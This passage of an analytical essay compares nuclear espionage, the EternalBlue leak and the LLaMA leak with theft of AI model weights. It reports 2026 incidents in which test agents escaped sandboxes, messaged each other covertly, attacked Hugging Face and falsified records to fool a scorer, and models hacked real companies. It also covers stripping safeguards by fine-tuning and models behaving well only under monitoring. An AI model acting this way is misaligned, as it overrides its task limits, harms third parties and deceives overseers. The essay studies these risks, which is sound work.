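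That programme began with a design that did not work. Within months, the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam and his colleagues calculated that Teller's bomb would need enormous amounts of tritium, a scarce form of hydrogen, and that its fuel would probably not keep burning even if it lit. Bethe, who had led the theoretical work at Los Alamos during the war, later said that they could have done these calculations before Truman decided. He also pointed out that Fuchs could have given the Soviet Union only the same mistaken ideas. Fear of what a rival had stolen helped commit the United States to a major weapons programme before anyone had done the basic checks. The main harm in this case was wasted effort, and in early 1951 Teller and Ulam found a design that worked.

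Truman's order in turn hurried the Soviet Union. Soviet physicists had recommended a hydrogen bomb programme in the summer of 1949, but Beria had done nothing. After Truman's announcement, Beria quickly had orders drafted, and Stalin signed them within the month.

Historians disagree about how much the 1949 test itself caused. Gordin thinks it gave a powerful new argument to people who already wanted to escalate, and that the Soviet Union would almost certainly have built a hydrogen bomb even if the United States had not. Schweber and Wellerstein, two of the reviewers of his book in *Contingencies of the early nuclear arms race* (2011), object that he still makes too much of a single event, as though the rest of the Cold War had followed from it. Espionage probably brought the hydrogen bomb decisions forward by a year or two. It is much harder to argue that there would have been no arms race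 without the spying, since Stalin wanted his own bomb and Teller had been working on the hydrogen bomb since 1942.

As in the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, the leader hurried only once it knew that a rival was close. The United States stepped up its programme when the Soviet test showed that the Soviet Union had caught up, and again when Fuchs's confession suggested that the Soviet Union might have the hydrogen bomb too. It had not done so when Fuchs passed on the atomic bomb design in 1945, because it did not know about the leak.

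### Hall's argument against monopoly

According to the Nuclear Museum's profile of Hall, he said in 1997 that he had believed an American monopoly was dangerous and that countries should share atomic information. He did not think of himself as helping one side to win. The FBI questioned him in 1951, but prosecutors never charged him.

The journalist David Lindorff also argues, as ScheerPost's *The Un-Oppenheimer* (2024) reports, that Hall and Fuchs may have saved the world by making it impossible for either side to use the bomb without being destroyed. Sakharov similarly defended his own work by saying that the world was safer with more than one nuclear power. They had some reason to worry, since the United States had used the bomb twice against Japan when no other country had one.

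The monopoly years are evidence on the other side. The Federation of American Scientists notes that the West did not use its advantage to attack or start a preventive war. During the Berlin crisis of 1948, when Soviet forces blockaded the western part of the city, Truman would not even approve planning for the bomb's use. The United States also had too few bombs to destroy the Soviet Union, with 13 in 1947 and 56 in 1948. The monopoly may have done little to restrain Stalin either. The historian Barton Bernstein, in the same set of reviews as Schweber and colleagues, doubts that Stalin had any real plans for military expansion that the American bomb could have deterred.

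The Soviet bomb may have helped both to start the Korean War and to limit it. Gordin and Burr both think the Soviet test emboldened Stalin to approve North Korea's invasion of the South in 1950, although Gordin cautions that the North Korean archives remain closed. Truman and Eisenhower both considered using atomic bombs in the war but decided against it, and Gordin cites fear of Soviet escalation as one of their concerns.

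Timing weakens the claim that the spies kept the peace. The Soviet Union would have had the bomb by about 1951 or 1952 anyway, so the spies are responsible only for the effects of getting it sooner. Stalin used up his only bomb in the 1949 test, and by the end of 1951 he had just a handful that his forces could deliver. Even if mutual deterrence prevented a war in the 1960s, it would have done so without Hall and Fuchs. An American monopoly lasting decades might have been dangerous, but it was never likely.

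### Where the comparison with AI weights fails

*Notes on Dark Sun*, a reader's notes on Richard Rhodes's history of the hydrogen bomb, compares the leaking of atomic secrets with leaks from today's AI laboratories. The comparison works best for algorithmic secrets. A rival who obtains them, like one who obtains a bomb design, learns what to build and which dead ends to avoid, but still has to build it. The Soviet Union took four years to build a bomb after receiving the plutonium design, and it spent most of that time on mines, reactors and factories.

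Weights are more like a finished bomb than a bomb design. A thief with enough suitable chips can run a stolen model almost at once, so the theft could remove nearly all of the holder's lead on that model, compared with a fifth to a third in the Soviet case. A thief without the chips is closer to Stalin's position in 1945, when he had the design but no reliable supply of uranium. At the Carnegie Council, Gordin recommended controlling uranium to stop nuclear weapons from spreading, because secrets get out. Limits on the sale of advanced chips rest on similar reasoning. But chips can run one model after another, unlike plutonium, which is used up when a bomb explodes.

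The holder of an AI lead might also take longer to notice that a rival had caught up. The United States learned that its nuclear monopoly was over by detecting radioactive dust that had drifted across an ocean from the Soviet test. A government that ran a stolen model inside its own data centres would leave no comparable sign.

The most important difference is that a bomb has no aims of its own. Soviet scientists had to worry about whether their copy would explode, but not whether it was deceiving them. Deterrence depended on each government being able to choose not to use its weapons. Even if a monopoly on advanced AI were as dangerous as Hall thought a nuclear monopoly was, giving a misaligned model to a second government would not create the balance he wanted, because neither government could count on controlling its copy.

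## The theft of EternalBlue: a secret tool in less careful hands

EternalBlue was a secret tool that the US National Security Agency (NSA) used to break into Windows computers. In April 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published it online. Within eleven weeks, hackers working for North Korea and Russia had used it in attacks that cost billions of dollars. The theft bears on what happens when more parties get hold of something dangerous, and on whether they handle it less carefully than the original holder did, though it had little to do with a race. Like a model's weights, and unlike a bomb design, EternalBlue was a finished product that a thief could use almost at once.

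### How the NSA lost it

Complex software almost always contains mistakes, and some of them let intruders in. An exploit is a tool that takes advantage of such a mistake. The software's maker can fix the mistake with a patch, an update that users install, but only once the company knows about the mistake. The NSA knew about the mistake in Microsoft's software that EternalBlue exploited while Microsoft was still unaware of it.

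The Shadow Brokers first appeared in August 2016, when they posted tools for attacking equipment from companies such as Cisco and Fortinet (Fortune, 2016). They also held an auction, but Gianpaolo Russo, a fellow at Indiana University, writes that it failed to interest the governments and companies they most wanted to attract. In January 2017 they published screenshots of what they said was an NSA toolkit for Windows dating from 2013, which included EternalBlue.

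The security expert Bruce Schneier writes in *WannaCry and Vulnerabilities* that the NSA alerted Microsoft once it realised that the Shadow Brokers had stolen EternalBlue. Microsoft released a patch on 14 March 2017. On 14 April the group published a bundle of the stolen tools, including EternalBlue.

The patch came seven months after the group's first release. An earlier warning would have protected users sooner, though the NSA may not have known in August 2016 which tools the group had. According to The Week's *Snowden shared the NSA's codewords. A new leak reveals the actual code*, the agency still did not know after 15 months of investigation whether outsiders had hacked it or an insider had leaked the tools.

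The Shadow Brokers may not have been the only outsiders with NSA tools. CBS News' *Hackers linked to China repurposed NSA's cyberweapons, report says* describes the security company Symantec's finding that hackers linked to the Chinese government used related tools as early as 2016, at least a year before the April 2017 leak. CERT-EU (2019), the cybersecurity team of the EU's institutions, notes that nobody knows how the hackers got the tools. Symantec's finding became public only in 2019, so hackers who kept quiet about their tools escaped public notice for about three years.

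### WannaCry and NotPetya

On 12 May 2017, four weeks after the leak, ransomware called WannaCry began spreading from computer to computer around the world. It locked victims' files and demanded payment to unlock them. The British National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017) put the toll at more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries. The White House later put it at more than 300,000 in 150 countries, according to MPR News' *U.S. says North Korea 'directly responsible' for 'WannaCry' ransomware attack* (2017).

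WannaCry badly disrupted the National Health Service in England, though the NHS was not a specific target. The NHS had 236 trusts, which ran hospitals and other services. WannaCry locked 34 of them out of their devices, and another 46 reported disruption, in many cases because they had shut down their own systems as a precaution. NHS England identified 6,912 appointments that hospitals had cancelled and estimated that the total was about 19,500. Five hospitals had to send emergency patients elsewhere.

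The attack could have been much worse, but on the first evening a security researcher activated a kill switch in the program, which stopped it from locking new machines. Tom Bossert, President Trump's homeland security adviser, admitted at a White House briefing in December that "to some degree, we got lucky". He blamed the North Korean government for the attack and said that Britain, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and Japan agreed.

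NotPetya followed on 27 June. The security company ESET estimated that 80% of the damage was in Ukraine, according to Axios' *White House confirms NotPetya malware was Russian military operation* (2018), but the malware also spread to companies across the world. The Danish shipping company Maersk alone lost $300 million. A hospital group in Pennsylvania lost access to its most important systems for about a week, and to its administrative systems for almost a month. Estimates of the worldwide cost run as high as $10 billion, according to CyberScoop's *US charges Russian GRU officers for NotPetya, other major hacks*.

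Britain and the United States attributed NotPetya to the Russian military in February 2018. The White House called the attack "reckless and indiscriminate" and part of an effort to destabilise Ukraine. In October 2020 American prosecutors charged six Russian military intelligence officers over this and other attacks (U.S. Department of Justice, *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged*, 2020), but no court has tested the charges.

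### Who used it carefully, and why

Bossert said that the United States is very careful with the flaws it keeps and uses them for specific purposes, whereas North Korea had turned one into a weapon and released it recklessly. He was defending his own government, and outsiders cannot check whom the NSA spied on with EternalBlue. But nobody has accused the NSA of using it to lock hospital computers in dozens of countries.

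WannaCry victims who paid the ransom did not get their files back, and once word got out, others stopped paying. Bossert inferred that the attackers mainly wanted to cause havoc. Rick Ledgett, the NSA's deputy director until April 2017, argued in *No, the U.S. Government Should Not Disclose All Vulnerabilities in Its Possession* (Ledgett, 2017) that they had simply written poor ransomware. Either explanation supports the worry that a thief will be less careful with a tool than its original holder.

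But the NSA also had a practical reason for restraint, since an attack on hundreds of thousands of computers would have revealed the flaw to Microsoft and ended the tool's usefulness. By May 2017 the flaw was public and Microsoft had patched it. The tool was losing value as more people installed the update, so an attacker had little reason to save it for later.

The China-linked hackers who had related tools in 2016 behaved much more like the NSA. They used the tools against targets in Europe and Asia, and apparently not in the United States. The tools were still secret, so these hackers also had something to lose by using them conspicuously. Recklessness seems to have depended both on who had the tools and on whether the tools were still secret.

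A state that secretly obtained an AI model's weights might likewise avoid spectacular uses that would reveal the theft. This caution would offer only limited reassurance if alignment is hard, because a government can hide a model inside its own research programme without testing whether it is safe.

Ledgett also doubts that the theft made much difference, because the attackers would probably have used other flaws without these. This is fairly convincing for NotPetya. Ledgett says it did most of its damage with stolen login details rather than an exploit, and American prosecutors accuse the same Russian unit of attacking Ukraine's power grid with other programs in 2015 and 2016. His argument is less convincing for WannaCry, whose makers relied on a flaw that Microsoft had patched two months earlier. They might have been saving a better one, but it seems more likely that the leak gave them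 an ability they lacked, which would mean the theft made the most difference for the less capable attackers.

### Was keeping the flaw secret careless too?

Two days after WannaCry began, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, blamed governments that stockpile software flaws instead of reporting them. In *The need for urgent collective action to keep people safe online*, he compared the theft to someone stealing Tomahawk missiles from the American military. He wanted an international rule requiring governments to report the flaws they find. On this view, the NSA put Windows users at risk even before the theft by keeping the flaw secret, because someone else could find it or steal the tool.

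Ledgett answers that the NSA has historically disclosed more than 90% of the flaws it finds, and that disclosing the rest would be unilateral disarmament. He writes that American forces and spies use such tools every day and that other countries would keep theirs. He objects to the missile comparison because it places all the blame on the government, when software companies had created the flaws and many customers had failed to install the patch.

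The NSA would presumably keep the flaws most useful for breaking into computers, which are also the most dangerous to lose, so the 90% figure does not settle the matter. It is also unclear whether anyone outside the agency had weighed the risk of keeping EternalBlue. *The U.S. Government and Zero-Day Vulnerabilities*, an article from Columbia University, points out that the NSA largely made such decisions by itself until the White House strengthened a joint review in January 2014. If the toolkit in the Shadow Brokers' screenshots did date from 2013, the NSA had EternalBlue before that change and kept it for at least three years.

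The NSA may well have been more careful than North Korea or Russia in using EternalBlue, but it did not store it carefully enough. An AI developer could likewise test a model thoroughly before releasing it but guard the weights poorly. If a thief then used the stolen model to cause a disaster, the developer's own caution in using it would be a weak defence.

### What the agency could still do

The NSA could not get its tool back, but it could make the tool much less useful by telling Microsoft about the flaw. This meant that the NSA could no longer use the tool against any computer with Microsoft's patch either. Schneier thinks the patch, released in March, prevented a true disaster when the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue a month later.

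The patch protected only those who installed it. NHS Digital, the health service's technology body, sent critical alerts in March and April telling organisations to update their systems. It had no power to make them comply, and the health department had no formal way to check whether they had. Before the attack, NHS Digital had assessed the security of 88 trusts, and all had failed.

Every NHS organisation that WannaCry infected had unpatched or outdated Windows systems. The auditors found that most of the infected devices ran Windows 7, for which the March patch was available, although Ledgett emphasises Windows XP, an old version that Microsoft had stopped supporting. He is more convincing on why organisations delay updates. Many have adapted their software to work with a particular version of Windows, so an update can break systems they depend on.

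NotPetya struck 105 days after the patch was released and more than six weeks after WannaCry had shown why the patch mattered. Even a fully patched computer was not always safe, because an attacker could enter it with a stolen administrator's password.

### What would count as a patch for a stolen model?

Microsoft's patch changed the software that EternalBlue attacked and left the thieves' copies of the tool as they were. The patch worked because EternalBlue relied on one mistake in one company's product. A capable AI model does not depend on any single mistake, so if its owner fixes one flaw that the model can exploit, a thief can have the model look for another.

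The nearest equivalent is to repair a lot of software before a dangerous model spreads. In April 2026 the American AI developer Anthropic began doing this with Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company limited access to it. *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Anthropic and about 50 partners used the model to find more than 10,000 serious flaws in their own and other people's software in the first weeks. The aim was to prepare for similar models elsewhere, but the same repairs would also protect against a thief with a stolen copy.

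Finding the flaws was much easier than fixing them. By 22 May Anthropic had reported about 530 serious flaws to the maintainers of open-source software, who had fixed 75. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. By October the project had verified at least 129,000 flaws, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026). The security company VulnCheck then counted 37,966 findings on Anthropic's own list, of which Anthropic had marked only 217 as fixed (*After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings*, 2026).

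That count probably makes the repairs look slower than they are. Anthropic says maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it, and some of the findings were duplicates or did not need fixing. Companies can also repair their own products quickly. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in a single version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview. But a patch helps only the users who install it, as the NHS found.

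Defenders also need time to make repairs. *Anthropic is limiting access to its latest AI model, Mythos* (Nolan, 2026) cites a security executive who said Anthropic estimated that such abilities would become widely available in six to 18 months. A theft of the weights could give an attacker the same abilities immediately, before defenders had finished most of the repairs.

More secure software would not protect against a thief's other uses of a model. If a rival used stolen weights to speed up its AI research, for example, no patch would restore the original owner's lead.

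Misalignment weakens the comparison further. Nolan points out that a person had to choose to use the NSA's tools, whereas in safety tests Mythos sometimes used its hacking abilities to pursue some other goal, in ways that surprised its developers. If a stolen model has a dangerous flaw of that kind, the original holder can retrain its own copy but cannot recall or update the thief's.

The holder could still warn the thief, much as the NSA warned Microsoft. Microsoft had good reason to listen because it wanted to protect its customers. But a government that had just stolen a model might suspect the warning was a trick to stop it from using the model, much as Beria at first suspected a trick in the British atomic report in 1941. Detailed test results would be more persuasive than a warning alone, especially if the thief could repeat the tests on its own copy.

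## The LLaMA leak and the 2026 agent incidents: why a misaligned model cannot be recalled

In March 2023, a week after Meta announced its LLaMA language models, copies leaked and spread across the internet, and Meta could not get them back. LLaMA was too weak to be very dangerous, but a thief could also spread copies of a model that its developer later finds to be misaligned. Between July and September 2026, four American developers admitted that their models had attacked real organisations during testing. OpenAI, one of the four, responded partly by locking away the weights of the model most responsible, which worked because, as far as anyone knows, nobody else had a copy.

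### How LLaMA spread

Meta announced LLaMA, a family of four models with up to 65 billion weights, on 24 February 2023. It offered the files to researchers who applied, and approved applications case by case. On 3 March an anonymous user posted a download link on the message board 4chan. The link used BitTorrent, where people who download a file also send pieces of it to others, so there was no central server to shut down.

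Meta sent takedown requests to sites where people share code and models, including GitHub and Hugging Face, and the sites removed some copies and download tools. This made the files a little harder to find, but people who had already downloaded them still had their copies and could share them again.

Other people quickly made the models easier to use. About a week after the leak, the programmer Georgi Gerganov published llama.cpp, a program that could run the smallest LLaMA model on a laptop. The program stored each weight in about 4 bits instead of 16, which shrank the model file from about 13 gigabytes to about 4.

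On 13 March a Stanford team announced Alpaca, a version of the same small model that could follow instructions. The team had trained it for less than $600 in total, using 52,000 examples written by one of OpenAI's models. It published the examples and the training code but held back the weights. Anyone with the leaked file could repeat the work, and hobbyists did so within days. Stanford closed its public demonstration after about a week because of the cost and the model's unreliable answers, but that did not affect the versions other people had made.

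The leak's lasting effect is hard to separate from Meta's own decisions. In July 2023 Meta released LLaMA's successor, Llama 2, for almost anyone to download, so the leak may have brought public access forward by only four or five months. The leak is good evidence of how fast weights can spread and how cheaply others can build on them. Later models provide better evidence on whether safeguards survive, because the original LLaMA had not been trained to refuse harmful requests.

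### Safeguards in other people's hands

Some of a model's safeguards run alongside it, such as filters that block dangerous requests and monitors that look for misuse. Others are in the weights, because the developer has trained the model to refuse such requests. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, point out that anyone who has the weights can trivially turn off the safeguards that run alongside the model.

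The second kind takes slightly more work. The usual method is fine-tuning, which is a little extra training on new examples. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) cites one experiment that undid the safety training of the largest Llama 2 chat model for less than $200 of computing power, and another that needed only about a hundred examples. The models in those experiments are now old, but the problem remains. Casper and colleagues conclude that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so developers can at best make the job laborious. People have already published thousands of text models with the safeguards deliberately removed.

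Filtering dangerous material out of the training data is a more durable approach, because people cannot easily prompt or train a model to use knowledge it never had. Some recent attempts greatly reduced what models knew about biological threats. One used less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model, although it threw out many harmless documents. But an attempt on OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss had little effect. Casper and colleagues judge that filtering works better for whole fields of science than for general tendencies such as refusing harmful requests. They do not know whether it can remove the ability to attack computers while keeping the ability to defend them.

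Filtering offers even less protection against misalignment, because it limits what a model knows but not what it will try to do. The models a rival would most want to steal are valuable for skills such as programming and AI research, which their developers would be unwilling to filter out.

A thief has to do something to remove a safeguard, but misalignment comes with the stolen weights. The thief might not want it or know about it, and the developer might not know about it either, as OpenAI found in 2026.

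### OpenAI's models and Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several models could break into software. It ran many AI agents, each a copy of a model working alone on one task, inside isolated virtual computers called sandboxes. The agents were supposed to have no internet access and no contact with one another. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents mainly responsible for what followed were copies of a research model it had never intended to release.

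The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever answered correctly. Agents stuck on these tasks began looking for ways to cheat. They found a way to leave messages for one another on a shared OpenAI system, and then found a way to reach the internet. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

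METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, found that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test would be scored. They had already worked out how to produce the right answers, but they expected the scoring program to check how they had got them as well, so they kept looking for a way to deceive it. OpenAI's version of the test made no such check, so the attack gained them nothing.

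Many agents noted in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task, then joined it anyway. One stopped because it had no permission to run code on Hugging Face's systems, but resumed when another agent posted "GO". Others refused to take part, and some tried to stop the transfer of private data.

These agents were misaligned, though their unintended goal was only to get a passing grade. OpenAI traced the behaviour partly to training. Elaborate cheating became more common during one of the training runs that contributed to the main model, and the training process then rewarded it. The company also suspects that training other agents to work in teams taught these agents to look for partners.

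OpenAI stopped the tests, quarantined the main model's weights and paused some of its training. It now requires automated monitoring of its more capable models' reasoning during such tests, and is training models to stop when a task turns out to be impossible. Hugging Face closed the routes the agents had used and found no sign that they had altered its public models or data, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*.

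Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had disclosed earlier the same week that an unreleased model had also got out of its sandboxes during other tests.

METR's investigation had limits. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI and received about 1,300 agents' records. The records were so long that the investigators relied heavily on AI systems to read them, and they describe those systems as often unreliable. The investigators did not examine the earlier incidents during training or the agents' later attack on OpenAI's own network. In *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, Jackson and Ford (2026) found these limits even more alarming than the details of the attack. Still, the central findings rest on the agents' own messages and reasoning, and OpenAI's account agrees with those findings.

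### Anthropic, Google and Meta

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched the records of 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases, the earliest in April, in which its Claude models had broken into real organisations. The models were doing exercises that required them to find a piece of secret information on a simulated network. Anthropic told them they had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside tester.

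The three models involved behaved differently. The oldest, Opus 4.7, realised in all four of its runs that it had reached a real company, but carried on. In at least one run, it accessed a database of real business records. Mythos 5 published malicious software on a public site, where 15 real systems ran it within about an hour. It had noted that this would be wrong on the real internet, then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation. The newest model, which Anthropic had built for internal research, stopped when it concluded that its target was real.

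This might mean that newer models behave better, but Anthropic warns that three isolated incidents are not a controlled comparison. It considers the incidents closer to failures of test design than of alignment. That description is reasonable for the runs where the model believed the targets were simulated, but it fits Opus 4.7 less well. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on the day it found the first signs of the incidents, and informed the organisations it could reach. It had reached two by the end of July, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

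Google's Gemini models broke into three companies in May, also during a test run by Irregular. The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026) reports that Google learned of this at the end of July and decided it did not need to tell the public. According to Kerns's *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (2026), Google confirmed the story in September, after the *Wall Street Journal* had reported it. The models reportedly took no information. Free Press Journal's *Gemini Autonomously Hacked Three Real Companies During Google's Cybersecurity Test* (2026) says that the affected companies have been told and that testing procedures have changed.

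Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 broke into one company during another test with Irregular and, according to Mann in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, changed that company's internal systems. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI to admit* that Meta promised a full account once it had the facts. In a letter, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) questioned whether the company's containment and monitoring were adequate. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* attributes the problem to internet access that the firm had unintentionally left on, and describes the problem as fixed.

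OpenAI's case is the strongest evidence of misalignment, because its agents broke through barriers and many of them knew they were exceeding their task. In the other cases, capable models mostly did harm because they misunderstood their situation. The incidents are also evidence against the assumption that model holders are careful. But in all four cases, the developer still controlled the model and could intervene.

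### The correction cycle, with and without control

A developer that hosts its own model can notice a fault, restrict the model, retrain it, replace the old version and shut that version down. OpenAI's response shows how much each of these steps depends on controlling the computers.

Even OpenAI was slow to notice what the agents were doing. One of its teams saw an agent using the message board and reaching the internet in late May, but the people handling a related breakdown in early July did not understand what that meant. An alert on 19 July led OpenAI to the agents, almost eight weeks after the first sighting. OpenAI believes its current monitoring system would have triggered an alert more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face.

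If a copy runs on a thief's computers, the developer cannot see its behaviour. The developer may still find a fault in its own copy and infer that the thief's copy has the same one, but it will miss any fault that appears only in tasks the thief sets, or that the thief introduces by altering the model. Toh and Jain stress that safety tests apply to the version tested, and a modified copy may fail tests that the original passed.

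Restricting a model is usually the quickest remedy. Under its new rules, OpenAI expects staff to pause the work that triggered a severe alert if they cannot show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The company also found that the instructions and surrounding software it uses in ChatGPT can make a model more than 100 times less likely to compromise computer systems in this test. The weights contain neither the pause rule nor these instructions and software, so a thief who copies only the weights gets the model without them, although a thief who knew they mattered could write substitutes.

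Retraining takes longer, because the developer should first find the cause. According to The Decoder, METR wants investigators to trace misbehaviour to the training runs that encouraged it, but admits that a full inquiry could take weeks or months. A thief with only the finished weights would lack the material the developer has for this work, which includes the training data, the grading programs and usually earlier versions of the model to compare.

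The thief could still fine-tune the model to stop doing whatever looked wrong. This is as cheap as removing safeguards, and it may be enough for a simple fault. It is riskier if the model is pursuing an unintended goal, because the extra training may change only the behaviour the thief has seen. The model would then look repaired, and the thief would have less reason to keep checking it.

The developer can move all its users to a repaired version once one is ready. When outside testers found in April 2025 that an update to GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI restored the previous version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month. OpenAI could publish a better version of that model but could not make anyone use it.

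A stolen copy also stays as it was on the day of the theft. If newer Claude models are better at stopping when they reach a real target, someone who had stolen Opus 4.7 would still have the model that kept going. The developer could fix this only by giving the thief the better model, and it would have strong reasons not to.

A developer that controls every copy of a model can easily shut it down. The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in Congress two days after OpenAI's disclosure, would require large developers to keep the technical ability to slow their systems down, among other controls. Such a switch works only on computers the developer controls. A thief could switch off its own copy, but if it had sold or shared the weights, neither it nor the developer could recall them.

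After a theft, only the thief can make the stolen copy safer. This can add a lot of risk even if the model's fault rarely causes harm. Suppose a faulty model has a 1% chance each month of causing a serious accident. A developer that withdraws it after three months has run a risk of about 3%. A thief who never hears about the fault and uses the model for a year runs a risk of about 11%.

### Faults found after the theft

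Suppose that in late June 2026 a spy had copied the weights of the model behind the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI quarantined the model in July, but the spy's government would have kept using its copy. The government's first detailed warning would have been OpenAI's public report on 26 August. The report describes the main patterns of misbehaviour, so it would have made the stolen copy somewhat safer. But it calls the model only "Internal Model 1", so the thieves might not have recognised it as the one they had stolen.

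They would also have lacked most of OpenAI's test results. For example, OpenAI knew which tasks its models had never solved, and therefore where agents were most likely to start cheating. A competent thief could run its own tests and, unlike an outside investigator, could read all the model's reasoning and examine the weights directly. But testing is expensive and depends on knowing what to look for. METR used about $400,000 of computing credits to briefly investigate an incident that OpenAI had already found.

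Anthropic looked for intrusions only because OpenAI had just disclosed one, and it found cases it had missed for up to three months. A thief who follows the news could benefit from such disclosures too. But Anthropic released only a small part of its evidence, to protect the organisations its models had attacked, and a company has even more reason to keep a fault private if disclosing it would reveal how an unreleased model works.

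### Successors trained with the stolen model

A thief might retire the stolen model after using it to develop a better one. Recalling the original would then not be enough, even if it were possible. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, describes a "misalignment cycle" in which a misaligned model passes its faults on to its successors.

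AI agents now write most of the code at some developers, and help select training data and grade the answers of models in training. A misaligned agent could choose data or give grades that lead the next model to share its goals. It could also weaken the tests meant to reveal the problem. If the developer then used the new model for the same work, the fault could persist through several generations, each more capable than the last.

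Nobody has yet documented a full cycle of this kind, and it might be difficult for a model to carry out deliberately, because it would have to influence its successor in a specific way without spoiling the training or alerting its users. But the fault could also spread without any plan. For example, a model that has learned to reward clever cheating might give high grades to another model's cheating because it mistakes the cheating for good work.

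A developer that discovers the problem can look through its records, find which models the faulty one helped to train, and check or discard them. It cannot do this for a thief's models, and may not know that they exist. A warning could still help, especially if it came early. Soon after the theft, the thief would have to give up only one file, but a year later it might have to discard every model it has built since.

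This danger is greatest in the kind of theft Aschenbrenner feared most, where a rival steals a model that can do AI research by itself. The rival would rely heavily on the stolen model because it would have fewer good models of its own to check the work. A thief who wanted the model only to translate documents or write software would have much less to fear from its influence on successor models.

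### A model that waits

Covert misalignment is the hardest case because the correction cycle may never begin. Bengio and colleagues found that models increasingly recognise tests, so a dangerous model could pass them. Pistillo and colleagues report that standard alignment tests recently failed to tell ordinary models from ones that researchers had deliberately trained to be misaligned.

The agents that attacked Hugging Face are a small example of behaviour that depends on who is watching. The scoring program never checked for cheating, but the agents thought it would read the records of their work, so some of them looked for ways to falsify those records and hide their cheating. METR estimates that agents succeeded in falsifying small parts of about 7% of the records it examined.

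A developer may decide to use a model it does not fully trust, as long as other systems monitor it and can stop it. The model might then behave well mainly because misbehaviour would fail. A thief who copied the model would not get these systems, and a model capable of noticing their absence might start to misbehave even if the thief had changed nothing.

The stolen model would first have to know that it had moved. Its new users could build their own monitors, and it might suspect that an apparently unguarded system was another test. A model that behaves well whenever it suspects a test could therefore keep behaving well long after a theft. But the same kind of suspicion can have the opposite effect, as in the Claude incidents, where Mythos 5 did actual damage because it had wrongly decided that nothing around it was real.

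### Limits to the danger

A stolen frontier model would spread less widely than LLaMA did. Whoever leaked LLaMA wanted everyone to have it, and its smallest version could run on a laptop. A state that stole a leading model would want to keep it to itself, and few other groups would have the chips to use it well. The attack on Hugging Face involved hundreds of copies running at once, so a thief with one or two servers could not have an accident on that scale.

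This protection weakens as hardware improves and people find ways to compress models, as Gerganov did with LLaMA. It also does little against major governments, the thieves who worry Aschenbrenner most, because they are likely to have the chips.

Stolen copies also become outdated. Open-weight models are less than a year behind the best closed ones, so a thief could soon download an equally good model and would then have less reason to keep using the stolen one. OpenAI expects that other models, including open ones, will soon be as capable as those that attacked Hugging Face. In such a case, a theft mainly brings forward a risk that was coming anyway. But the old model can still do as much harm as before unless people have improved their defences, and anything later models learned from it may outlast it.

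The thief's own interests provide some protection too. A government that steals a model to do research does not want agents that spend days trying to deceive a scoring program. If the stolen model's agents behaved like OpenAI's, the government would probably notice, then retrain them or go back to a model of its own. It might test the stolen model more thoroughly than its maker had, suspecting that someone had planted a flaw in it. Open misbehaviour is therefore much less worrying than it first appears. The thief's self-interest helps far less if the model does excellent work and shows no sign of a fault, because the thief would then have every reason to give it more to do.

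## The theft of Agent-2 in the AI 2027 scenario

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a forecast of AI progress written as a story. In the story, the Chinese government steals the weights of the best American model in February 2027, and both countries then race towards superintelligence. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, published it with four colleagues in April 2025. There is no confirmed theft of a finished frontier model to study, so the scenario is useful, mainly because it gives specific dates and numbers that readers can check against one another.

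Kokotajlo and colleagues set the story in 2027 because they thought artificial general intelligence was most likely to arrive that year, although their median estimates were somewhat later. They present the scenario as a prediction, not as advice. The leading American company is the fictional OpenBrain, whose models are called Agent-1, Agent-2 and so on, and its Chinese rival is DeepCent.

AI 2027 tracks progress with a research multiplier. A multiplier of 3 means that a company improves its methods as much in one week with AI's help as it would in three weeks without it. The multiplier includes delays such as waiting for experiments, but it leaves out gains from more chips, which the forecasters think have produced about half of past progress. A multiplier of 10 therefore makes overall progress only about five times as fast.

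### When to steal

By mid-2026 in the scenario, China has about 12% of the world's AI computing power, and DeepCent is about six months behind OpenBrain. The Chinese government starts merging the country's AI companies around DeepCent and builds an enormous data centre beside the Tianwan nuclear power plant. Its spies regularly obtain OpenBrain's algorithmic secrets. Stealing the weights is much harder, because they fill several terabytes on a well-guarded server. Chinese intelligence thinks it can do so, but perhaps only once, because OpenBrain would notice and tighten its security.

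The Chinese leadership has to decide whether to steal Agent-1 now or wait for a better model and risk being unable to steal it. Agent-1 initially makes OpenBrain's research 50% faster. Later versions double the original speed, and Agent-2 triples it by January 2027. OpenBrain keeps Agent-2 for its own research instead of releasing it, and the Chinese leadership decides to steal it.

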